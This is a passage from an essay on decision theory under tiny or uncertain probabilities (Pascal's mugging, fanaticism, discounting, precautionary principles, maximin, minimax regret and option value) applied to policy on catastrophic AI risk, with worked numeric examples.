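The same dilemma arises for losses. A 99.9% chance of 10 million deaths seems worse than a million certain deaths, a 99.8% chance of 100 million seems worse still, and so on. A reckless government would therefore sacrifice a million people to remove a 1 in 10²¹ chance of a large enough disaster. A timid government would at some point accept any increase in the death toll in return for a slight cut in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about losses especially implausible, because an extra year of suffering does not seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of suffering.

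These chains need stakes far larger than the present population. Starting from one death, the tenth trade already involves more deaths than there are people alive, while the probability is still 99%. If only living people count, a 1 in 10²¹ chance of killing everyone has an expected loss of less than a hundred-billionth of a life, which is small enough to ignore without a special theory.

Future people change this. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes a calculation in which Bostrom supposes that a future civilisation could support 10⁵² lives in digital form, and gives this only a 1% chance of being right. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then save

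10⁵² × 1/100 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

expected lives. (Bostrom's own total is 10²⁰, apparently a slip.)

### Limits on value

The simplest way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit. Suppose that saving N people is worth N / (N + 1 billion), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. A 1 in a million chance of saving any number of people is then worth less than one millionth, which is about the value of saving 1,000 people for certain. The mugger could promise as much as he liked without getting a larger payment.

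The drawback appears when the world is already going well. If a trillion people are flourishing in distant galaxies, the same formula makes saving a billion people here worth only about a millionth, the same as saving 1,000 people in an otherwise empty universe. It seems wrong that the importance of a billion lives depends on strangers whom nobody here can affect.

Limits on value can even encourage long shots. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, imagines someone who is almost certain that the world contains 10 billion people, but thinks there is a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance that they are the only person in it. One option would add 10⁶⁰ happy lives if the 10 billion people exist, and the other would add a single life if this person is alone. If 10 billion lives are close enough to the limit, the second option comes out better, even though it would almost certainly achieve nothing and would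 achieve very little if it worked.

Some economists limit utility, the weight an outcome gets in decisions, and leave value unlimited. They can then say that the billionth life matters as much as the first, but this approach leads to the same choices as limiting value would.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to resist fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and philosophers now call it Nicolausian discounting. Monton (2019) defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people who maximise expected utility can have a high probability of ending up poor and near death for no good reason.

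Published thresholds differ enormously. Barrett collects three of them. For each, the table adds the number of expected deaths a government could ignore if all 8 billion people alive faced the danger.

| Threshold | Proposed by | Expected deaths at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon, 1777 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet, 1785 | about 55,000 |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton, 2019 | 0.000004 |

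Buffon and Condorcet based their thresholds on everyday risks that individuals neglect, so the thresholds are much too high for a danger that threatens everyone at once. The British limit for radioactive waste that Kent cited was stricter, at one in a million a year. Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, likewise points out that people routinely insure and protect themselves against one-in-a-million dangers, and concludes that dangers at least that likely should not raise worries about Pascal's mugging. Monton's threshold, 1 in 2 quadrillion, is so low that it makes almost no difference unless future people count. At $10 million per life, eliminating a chance that small of killing everyone alive is worth about $40. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, notes that people have discussed how to respond to such wagers far more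 than where to set the threshold.

A fixed threshold for ignoring small probabilities also gives different answers depending on how finely someone divides the possibilities. A dam might have a 1% chance of failing next year. Splitting that risk by the minute of failure gives more than 500,000 possibilities, each with a chance of about 1 in 50 million. If that is below the threshold, someone who applies it to each possibility would ignore the whole 1% risk.

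Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, called tail discounting, which ranks a gamble's possible results from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends, up to the threshold, except to break ties. The dam's possible failures then count together, because they are all about equally bad. But a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives still counts for no more than a chance of creating one life if the first chance is just below the threshold and the second is just above it.

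Small risks can also add up. A government that applied Buffon's threshold would ignore a danger with a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in a year. But if it faced 1,000 such dangers, all independent, there would be about a 5% chance of at least one happening that year.

Tail discounting does not rule out all long shots. Barrett compares a charity that is certain to save 1,000 lives with research that has a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. Tail discounting favours the charity. But if there is also a 1% chance that those 10²⁷ lives will come about whatever anyone does, that outcome is no longer in the tail, and the extra 1 in 10¹⁸ chance counts in full. That chance is worth a billion expected lives, so tail discounting now favours the research.

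Barrett therefore leans towards ignoring tiny chances of *making* a large difference, rather than tiny chances of a large outcome. The charity is then the better choice whatever the background chance is. However, this rule can make people's preferences run in a circle. Suppose someone ignores changes in probability of 5% or less, and has a certain $1 million. They would pay $1 to swap it for a 95% chance of $1 million plus a sure $50. They would pay another $1 to go down to a 90% chance plus a sure $100. Their chance of $1 million is now ten percentage points lower than when they started, which is too much to ignore, so they pay a third dollar to get the certain $1 million back. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities either leads back to fanatical choices or produces circular preferences.

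Barrett accepts that such circles are strange but thinks fanatics face worse ones. Barrett compares the devil's trades to removing grains from a heap of sand. Removing a single grain never turns a heap into something else, yet a few grains are not a heap. Similarly, no slight cut seems to make a probability negligible, but 1 in 10²¹ may be negligible. This reasonably explains why every trade looks good, but it offers little help to a regulator, who has to decide whether the probability of a particular danger is negligible even though the boundary is vague.

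### Declining to use a formula

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, proposes a response that Beckstead and Thomas do not list. Physicists use quantum mechanics and general relativity without applying both to every problem, and Schwitzgebel thinks decision theory is similarly useful only within limits. In his view, people can disregard its results below some vague level of probability without being irrational. He refuses to specify that level exactly because he rejects the demand for an exact answer.

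The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in a comment that anyone with a settled tendency to accept or refuse each of the devil's offers will still be reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not they follow a formula. Schwitzgebel replied that it is reasonable not to commit to an answer in advance. A private person can do this, since they are unlikely to face such offers. Governments have less freedom, because officials often need to publish a rule before anyone knows which cases will come up, and people will want to know why one remote danger received money when another did not.

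### The case for fanaticism

Some philosophers think people should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) starts with a choice between two charities to which someone could give $2,000. One would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other studies computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future, and has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the malaria charity is better, but doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

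People who reject fanaticism must turn down some of the devil's trades. Wilkinson argues that they must also either rank some pairs of gambles differently from other pairs with exactly the same structure or react absurdly to tiny differences in probability. They may even have to reject a gamble now while knowing that they would prefer it whatever they later learned.

One argument concerns places nobody can affect. A timid person might think a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Suppose 1,000 people in a distant galaxy have a 9.9% chance of surviving some danger, whatever happens on Earth. The timid person can choose between two policies on Earth. The first has a 0.1% chance of saving 1,000 people, and works only if the distant people die. The second has a 9.9% chance of saving a trillion, and works only if the distant people survive.

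The second policy is obviously better. But when the distant people count too, the first gives a 10% chance that 1,000 people survive, and the second gives a 9.9% chance that a trillion and 1,000 survive. The timid person must therefore say that the first is at least as good. Wilkinson gives a similar argument about ancient Egypt. Both arguments rely on separability, the principle that people and events unaffected by a choice should not change which option is better.

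Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that fanatics cannot rely on separability either. In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The game saves 2 lives if this takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length adds one life to the expected total:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum for this game, W, is infinite. Two other games, X and Y, have the same probabilities but save one life fewer at each length, so they save 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is clearly better than either X or Y. By separability, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there.

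Russell then links the games with one extra coin flip. If the coin lands heads, X saves 1 life and Y saves twice W's result, minus 1. If it lands tails, X and Y swap results. Each game keeps the right probabilities, but together X and Y always save twice as many lives as W. Playing X and Y is therefore no worse than playing W twice, which contradicts what separability implied.

Fanatics can rebuild their argument by restricting separability to gambles with a finite number of possible outcomes. Russell finds the restricted principles less convincing and reaches no verdict on fanaticism, concluding that "All of the consistent views that emerge are very strange." Barrett adds that the restriction defeats the purpose of the principle, since we can't rule out that someone in a distant galaxy once played a St Petersburg game.

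Fanatics can also lose money through a series of trades that returns them to where they started. They value a St Petersburg ticket above any finite result, including every result the ticket could give. Offered a slightly better ticket, a fanatic will pay a little to swap. Once the better ticket gives its result, which must be finite, the fanatic will pay any finite price to get the first ticket back. Beckstead and Thomas also show that fanatics must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, as in Pascal's original wager.

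### Tarsney's middle position

Tarsney thinks most of this debate starts from the wrong kind of choice. People who work on preventing extinction think it has some middling probability, which they can change slightly. None of them thinks that humanity is certain to die out without their help and has a tiny chance of surviving with it. Voters are in a similar position, because their candidate usually has a fair chance already. People who dislike fanaticism should also object to giving up a sure benefit for a tiny change in a middling probability.

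But ignoring tiny shifts in probability can make every result worse, as a lottery with 1,000 equally likely results shows. At first, every result saves 1,001 lives. Each step then adds one life to every result and subtracts 1,001 from one of them, a different one each time. Someone who ignores shifts of 0.1% accepts each step as a sure gain of one life. After 1,000 steps, every result has gained 1,000 lives and lost 1,001, so the lottery is certain to save 1,000 lives instead of the original 1,001.

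Tarsney proves that this happens to anyone who always prefers some sure improvement to small enough shifts in probability, as long as every outcome could be improved. Tail discounting and limits on value avoid this only because they do not always ignore small shifts. For example, someone who uses tail discounting and thinks extinction has a 50% chance will sacrifice as much as any fanatic would to lower that chance very slightly.

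Tarsney responds by denying that reason requires a preference either way. People may have no settled ranking between a sure benefit and a tiny shift in probability, and can choose the sure benefit most of the time as long as they remember their earlier choices. In the lottery, such a person could accept 999 steps and refuse the last, which would leave them with one life fewer for certain. On this view, a government makes no mistake by spending its money on malaria instead of on reducing extinction risk by a billionth of a percentage point, or by doing the reverse. Tarsney offers no argument against fanaticism beyond its implausibility, so the position will appeal mainly to people who already reject fanaticism.

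### Dangers on both sides

Many people's first reaction to Pascal's mugging is that opposite possibilities cancel. One of the first readers to comment on Yudkowsky's post argued that refusing to pay might be as likely to save the imaginary victims as to kill them. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so refusing is slightly more likely to kill them. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even a tiny difference in probability would decide the choice. Barrett finds it "suspiciously convenient" to suppose that the chances cancel exactly in every case.

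New physics raises the same difficulty. AI research in fundamental physics might lead to a weapon, but it might also lead to a way of preventing some other catastrophe. Suppose that a ban would remove a 3 in a trillion chance of causing extinction, and would also remove a 2 in a trillion chance of preventing it. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the ban saves

(3 − 2) / 10¹² × 10¹⁶ = 10,000

expected lives. If the two chances are the other way round, the ban costs 10,000. Nobody can tell 3 in a trillion from 2 in a trillion, so the calculation shows that the choice matters a great deal but does not show which option to choose.

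The problem might extend to every decision. Tarsney notes that if history is sensitive enough to small events, any choice might have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson considers a worse result, that people who count all future lives equally and maximise expected value could not compare any two options.

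Evidence about how a danger works can show whether an action is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. A system that detects new viruses in sewage could conceivably cause a disaster, but biologists can explain in detail how it would help to stop one. A ban aimed at a new-physics weapon is more like the dropped pencil in Ord and colleagues' example, because no one has described a mechanism that would make the ban more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it.

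### Is AI risk a Pascalian case?

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are mostly far above the published thresholds. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is 38 times Buffon's limit. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* warns that people sometimes apply the term to any case with high stakes, whatever the probability. A person can worry about a 1% chance of extinction without being a fanatic. A critic may still object to the evidence and think that a 1% or 10% estimate has no basis.

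But Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, points out that one person's contribution may still have only a tiny chance of averting the catastrophe. Suppose that 10,000 researchers, contributing equally, together cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Each of them cuts it by 1 in a million, which is right at Lewis's line, and saves 8,000 expected lives among people now alive. If the whole effort cost $10 billion, a $1,000 donation would cut the risk by 1 in a billion, a thousand times below the line, and save 8 expected lives.

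Theories disagree about the value of the donor's contribution. Tail discounting gives it full value if extinction has a middling probability, while Barrett's preferred rule gives it none if the threshold is above 1 in a billion. In *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers compare such work with voting and cancer research. One replies that a cancer researcher has a decent chance of a real breakthrough, and that every voter helps maintain democracy even without changing the result.

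A government that funds the whole effort is in a different position from a donor, because it is buying a one-percentage-point cut in risk, which is too large to ignore under any published threshold. Rejecting the effort because each part achieves little would be a mistake, but the government does need evidence that the whole effort would achieve something.

A specific new-physics weapon is a much better candidate for a Pascalian case. Suppose Carroll's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Suppose also that, if it is wrong, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone would build a weapon that kills everyone, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a proposed ban would stop them. The ban then has a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance of saving humanity. Counting only people alive today, it saves 0.8 lives in expectation, worth $8 million. If each of the three guesses is ten times too high, the ban is worth $8,000.

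These are small sums for a government, and officials could weigh them like any other expense. The case becomes Pascalian when someone adds 10¹⁶ future lives. The same ban is then worth $10 trillion with the first set of guesses and $10 billion with the second, and if officials still resisted, an advocate could raise the number of future lives again, much as the mugger raised his offer. Advocates sometimes answer that they are not relying on a tiny probability, since even a 1% chance that the future is so large would be enough. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". The 1% multiplies a stake of 10¹⁶ lives, so it needs at least as much justification as the other guesses. Officials can limit how far advocates can inflate the stakes by first counting only people now alive, since advocates can't raise that number.

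## Which decision rules work without a reliable probability?

Officials without a reliable probability can still compare what each policy would cost if a danger were real and if it were not. Decision theorists have devised several rules for choosing on that basis, and these often lead to different choices. The table gives losses, in trillions of dollars, for three policies towards a possible danger from AI-driven science. The numbers are made up for illustration.

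| Policy | No danger | Manageable danger | Catastrophic danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Preparation | 1 | 3 | 60 |
| Restriction | 30 | 30 | 40 |

Preparation here means measures such as food reserves, spare hospital capacity and better laboratory security. Restriction means strict limits on AI research. These limits cost $30 trillion in lost cures and growth but make a catastrophe less damaging. At $10 million per life, a loss of $100 trillion is equivalent to 10 million deaths.

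*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the mistakes governments could make in deciding whether to sign a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. Wrongly refusing to sign could result in human extinction. A country that halts its research for no good reason gives up economic, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that break the treaty.

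Officials can reject some policies without any rule about uncertainty. A policy is "dominated" if an alternative does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. If other countries ignored a ban, it might lose 30, 40 and 130 in the three columns, worse than no action in each, so no action would dominate it. Dominitz and Manski (2025) report in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* near-universal agreement that people should discard dominated options first, but none on how to choose among the rest. Each policy in the table is best in one column, so none is dominated.

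### Worst cases and regrets

Under the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst losses in the table are 100, 60 and 40, so maximin favours restriction, which has the worst loss of 40.

Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss that any listed policy would have brought in the same circumstances. Across the three columns, the regrets are 0, 7 and 60 for no action; 1, 0 and 20 for preparation; and 30, 27 and 0 for restriction. The rule therefore selects preparation, whose largest regret is 20.

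*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two rules agree only in special cases. Maximin ignores what an unnecessary precaution costs. It would still favour restriction if the limits cost $49 trillion instead of $30 trillion, because restriction's worst loss would be $59 trillion, compared with $60 trillion for preparation. Minimax regret would favour restriction only if the limits cost less than $25 trillion. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, calls maximin "often too conservative" and minimax regret less so.

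Decision rules can disagree about which choice is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and it would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as 5, the worst possible loss is 17 with treatment and 12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. The largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson thinks doing nothing is the precautionary choice. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a guide to precaution because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

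One drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose a proposed automated defence system would limit the loss to $20 trillion in a catastrophe but do $50 trillion of damage otherwise. Preparation's largest regret rises from $20 trillion to $40 trillion, because the smallest possible loss in a catastrophe is now $20 trillion. Restriction's largest regret stays at $30 trillion, and the new system's is $50 trillion. The rule now selects restriction over preparation, although neither policy has changed.

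### Using a range of probabilities

Expected value requires probabilities, but they don't always have to be precise. Suppose that the manageable danger has a 10% chance and the catastrophic danger has a chance of p. The expected losses, in trillions of dollars, are then

no action: 1 + 100p
preparation: 1.2 + 59p
restriction: 30 + 10p.

The next table compares the three approaches.

| Measure | No action | Preparation | Restriction | Best policy |
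|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss (maximin) | 100 | 60 | 40 | Restriction |
| Largest regret | 60 | 20 | 30 | Preparation |
| Expected loss if p is 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 30.0 | No action |
| Expected loss if p is 1% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 30.1 | Preparation |
| Expected loss if p is 10% | 11.0 | 7.1 | 31.0 | Preparation |
| Expected loss if p is 60% | 61.0 | 36.6 | 36.0 | Restriction |

Preparation has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability p is between about 0.5% and 59%. Officials who agree that p is in that range can choose preparation without agreeing on its exact value. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this kind of reasoning, called break-even analysis, when people can at least set limits on what they don't know. A regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting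 because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

These results depend on the assumed size of the catastrophe. If every loss in the last column were ten times as large, minimax regret would favour restriction, and so would expected value for any p above about 13%. Anyone who can keep raising the assumed damage can therefore make both methods agree with maximin, and Weitzman's critics objected to uncapped losses for this reason.

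Some people want to be more careful because they distrust the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this attitude, called ambiguity aversion, from a general wish to give more weight to bad outcomes. An ambiguity-averse government might take the lowest and highest plausible values of p and give more weight to the highest. If the range runs from zero to 0.8%, equal weights give 0.4%, and no action is slightly better than preparation, with an expected loss of 1.40 against 1.44. Giving three-quarters of the weight to the highest value raises the figure to 0.6%, and preparation becomes better, with an expected loss of 1.55 against 1.60. Restriction could be best only if the highest plausible value were above 59%. This rule is much milder than maximin, which in this table is equivalent to assuming that the catastrophe is certain.

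A simpler proposal, the principle of insufficient reason, treats all the possibilities as equally likely. With a one-third chance for each column, the expected losses are 36.7, 21.3 and 33.3, so preparation is best. But if someone splits the catastrophic danger into three equally bad kinds, such as a weapon, a plague and a runaway AI, the expected losses across the five possibilities become 62, 36.8 and 36, and restriction is best. Sunstein considers the principle arbitrary, and the example supports him, since dividing the same danger into more categories was enough to change the recommendation.

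### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protection against serious harm before scientists have established it. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, contains a well-known weak version: where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty ..." to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't require any particular measure. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls such weak versions sensible.

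In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread in the United States and wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even when science has not fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. Critics took this to mean that developers must prove complete safety, which nobody can do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that developers would only have to meet a set standard.

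Martin Peterson has described a version that rules out any option with some chance of a result worse than a fixed limit. In the first table, only restriction remains if the limit is a loss of $50 trillion, and no option remains if it is $30 trillion.

Daniel Steel's version of the precautionary principle is more flexible because people specify the harm they want to avoid, how much evidence of it they need, and the remedy they recommend. The remedy must be consistent, meaning that the same rule does not also forbid it, and officials should pick the cheapest remedy that qualifies.

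The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when maximin is a reasonable form of precaution. In an example that Sunstein quotes, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities would be foolish to choose A. Gardiner adapted three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. People must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the options they reject. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic.

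Restriction in the first table does not meet these conditions, because people would care about losing $30 trillion in cures and growth. It would come much closer if the limits cost only $2 trillion. Its losses in the three columns would then be $2 trillion, $2 trillion and $12 trillion. Maximin and minimax regret would both favour it, and so would expected value whenever p was above about 1.6%.

This partly supports the complaint that Gardiner's rule is trivial, since most people would accept a cheap way to avoid a disaster without needing a principle. Economists also object that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Sunstein rejects this objection where people have no probabilities at all, but thinks it can apply where they have a range. If officials knew that p was between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin would still have them choose restriction over preparation. They would pay $29 trillion more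 if there was no danger, to avoid an expected loss of at most $10 billion from a catastrophe.

*There is no core to precaution* objects to the search for a single formula, arguing that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) proposes a rule that supports precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He argues that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and that politicians delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later. He also relies on Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty.

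By 2024 he had attached more conditions. Officials should ask how much worse the worst case is under one policy than under another, and what they would give up to avoid it. A society that spent heavily to remove each of 20 catastrophic dangers of unknown probability might have nothing left for other serious dangers with a 90% chance of happening. He still thinks strong protection is reasonable against a real catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be unwise. If people take too many precautions as a result, he writes, "so be it". That is easier to accept if the precaution costs $1 trillion than if it costs $30 trillion.

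### Does precaution forbid every option?

Sunstein's best-known objection is that a strong precautionary principle contradicts itself. It requires governments to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, but it also rules out regulations that create such risks, as nearly all regulations do. Limits on AI research, for example, could delay cures, or weaken a country's defences if its enemies continued the research. Taken literally, the principle would forbid all three policies in the table.

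Defenders answer that hardly anyone proposes a rule that covers every risk, however small. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and acting is often more or less dangerous than not acting. A rule against losses above $50 trillion forbids both inaction and preparation but allows restriction, so it does guide the choice.

Now suppose restriction weakens defences so much that a catastrophe under it would cost $70 trillion instead of $40 trillion. The $50 trillion rule then forbids every option, as Sunstein says. Under Steel's consistency requirement, officials would have to change the rule, perhaps by raising the limit to $65 trillion, which would permit only preparation. Maximin avoids this problem because it compares the worst cases, and it would now favour preparation too. So the objection defeats a flat ban on dangerous options but not every form of precaution. However, officials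 who can adjust the rule may be tempted to do so until it gives the answer they want.

Steel examined whether governments had historically been too cautious or not cautious enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he found long delays had often let serious harm continue, while many supposed cases of excessive precaution involved no regulation or very mild measures, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. Sunstein, by contrast, points out that advocates of maximin once applied it to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and he thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

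These histories are a limited guide to AI. A mistaken warning label does little harm, but strict limits on AI could themselves contribute to a catastrophe, as in Baum's dilemma.

### Which possibilities deserve attention?

All these rules start from a list of possible outcomes, and maximin is especially sensitive to what is on the list. Adding one imaginary disaster can change which option maximin selects.

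Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, examined this problem in debates about nanotechnology. He uses the term "mere possibility argument" for the reasoning that an action should be avoided just because it could lead to something terrible, or taken just because it could lead to something wonderful. Such arguments are sometimes sound. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, it is reasonable to warn him that it might be loaded, even with no evidence that it is.

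The warning is persuasive because the visitor loses nothing by putting the pistol down. Hansson contrasts it with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to diseased organs, because the devices might prove toxic after many years. Stopping that research could deprive patients of better treatments, so the mere possibility of harm is a much less persuasive reason to stop it.

People can also invent as many mere possibilities as they like. For example, almost any action could start a quarrel that eventually leads to a war. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities someone happens to have mentioned, or picking those that support a view one already holds. He proposes checking whether the same action could just as plausibly have an equally important effect in the opposite direction (the test of alternative effects), and whether the harm would be just as plausible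 without the action (the test of alternative causes).

A new-physics weapon does badly on both tests as an argument for limiting AI research. First, the research might as plausibly prevent a disaster as cause one. Second, human physicists might find the same force without AI, so an advocate of limits has to show that AI makes the weapon more likely, not just that it makes it arrive sooner. Engineered pathogens do better on the second test, since Esvelt's retrained model is some evidence that AI can add to the danger. But AI can also help people develop vaccines, so the first test is still a serious problem for the pathogen argument.

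Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, made these tests part of a longer procedure. People first look for possibilities that point in different directions, and scientists try to refute them or make them more specific. The arguments that survive go through the two tests. People then judge how serious each one is by asking whether the effect would be new, unlimited in space and time, or disruptive to a complex system. Finally, they look for a decision they could still defend in hindsight. A new-physics weapon would be very serious by these criteria, but Carroll's argument about unknown forces removes most versions of it at the scientific stage.

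Attention is limited too. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* argues that speculative scenarios about the brain have taken up attention that could have gone to problems affecting patients.

Most defenders of precaution accept some minimum standard of plausibility. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, says that a greater harm should require less evidence, but only once the threat has passed that minimum. Otherwise, fears about 5G phone networks could justify banning them because the imagined harm is so large. Applying this minimum resembles ignoring small probabilities, but it also depends on the quality of the evidence.

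To decide whether a worst case passes, Hopster would multiply the probability the evidence gives it by the probability that the evidence is sound. If a model gives a 10% chance of disaster and has a 1 in 5 chance of being right, the result is 2%. This is only a lower limit because it omits the chance of disaster if the model is wrong, which Ord and colleagues included in their formula.

A sharp line between possible and impossible can make a small change in the evidence matter too much. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose giving each possibility a weight between 0 and 1, according to how far it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to 1. Officials can then multiply each regret by its weight. If "no danger" has a weight of 1 and both dangers have a weight of w, the largest regret in the first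 table is 60w for no action, and either 1 or 20w, whichever is larger, for preparation. No action is better only if w is below 1/60. (Weighting maximin in the same way can produce perverse results. People may abandon a policy because the situation in which it works best has gained weight.)

Dominitz and Manski's method also allows for outcomes nobody has listed, provided officials can set an upper limit on how bad such an outcome might be. Suppose the listed outcomes all have full weight and the unlisted one has a weight of 0.1. Restriction's largest regret is $30 trillion, so restriction becomes the choice under minimax regret only if the unlisted outcome could cost over $300 trillion more under preparation than under restriction (0.1 × 300 = 30). Dominitz and Manski admit that choosing the weight and the limit may be hard, and plan to find out whether real decision-makers can do it.

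### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that reversible choices have extra value when officials may learn more about a danger later. This applies when the outcome is uncertain and at least one choice could have irreversible results.

For example, a government has to decide whether a company may publish an AI system for anyone to download. Once people have copied the system, nobody can recall it. There is a 90% chance that it is safe, in which case publication brings $100 billion in benefits, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case publication causes $800 billion in damage. Publishing now has an expected value, in billions of dollars, of

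(0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 800) = 10.

This passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose that a year of testing would show for certain whether the system was safe, and that the delay would cost $20 billion of the benefits. The government could then allow publication only if the system passed, which is worth

0.9 × 80 = 72.

Waiting is therefore worth $62 billion more than publishing at once, even though publishing at once looked worthwhile.

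The value of waiting depends on how much people learn. If the test never fails a safe system but catches only half of the dangerous ones, there is a 5% chance of publishing a dangerous system after the delay. Waiting is then worth

(0.9 × 80) − (0.05 × 800) = 32,

which is still better than publishing now. If the test catches fewer than about 22% of dangerous systems, the government should not wait for it.

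Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, compares such precautions to buying a financial option, which means paying now for the right to act later. But delay can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die waiting for a cure. Sunstein quotes US government guidance that told agencies to consider deferring a decision when data were lacking, but noted that delay has costs.

Officials cannot test whether an undescribed new-physics weapon is possible, so a general pause in research would have little option value. They can instead watch for confirmation of a new particle or force that acts on ordinary matter. Until then, they lose little by leaving research open, as long as they would hear of such a discovery before anyone could exploit it.

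### Policies that work across many models

Analysts can look for a policy that does acceptably under many models, rather than the best policy for the most likely model. This is called robust decision-making. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies a version of it to climate policy. The paper assembles 100 models from published work, uses them to derive candidate policies, and tests each policy across a range of possible futures. It averages over uncertain numbers within each model but not across models, then chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Allowing for model error in this way favoured faster emissions cuts.

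If officials accept any policy that comes within $20 trillion of the best result in every column of the first table, only preparation qualifies. Preparing also limits the loss from relying on the wrong forecast. Suppose p is one of the two tournament medians, 0.38% or 3%. At 0.38%, the expected loss from preparing is about $44 billion higher than from doing nothing, but at 3%, the expected loss from doing nothing is about $1 trillion higher.

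A policy can only be robust across the models that somebody has tested. Dominitz and Manski say there was no reason to think any of the six models used in earlier climate research was correct. AI researchers have far fewer than 100 published models of how a catastrophe would unfold.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help even if the existential risk is negligible. This tests robustness at the low end of the probability range. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that speculative estimates cannot justify costly policies such as restrictions on open releases of AI models. Preparation can pass their test because, even with no chance of a catastrophe, it is worth its cost if the manageable danger is more than 12.5% likely. Chisholm and Clarke favour similar "dual purpose" measures, which bring other benefits even if they fail at their main purpose.

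One reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Preparation still leaves a loss of $60 trillion in a catastrophe, and restriction is better when p is above 59%. A government that looked only for measures that are useful when the risk is negligible might never plan for restriction.

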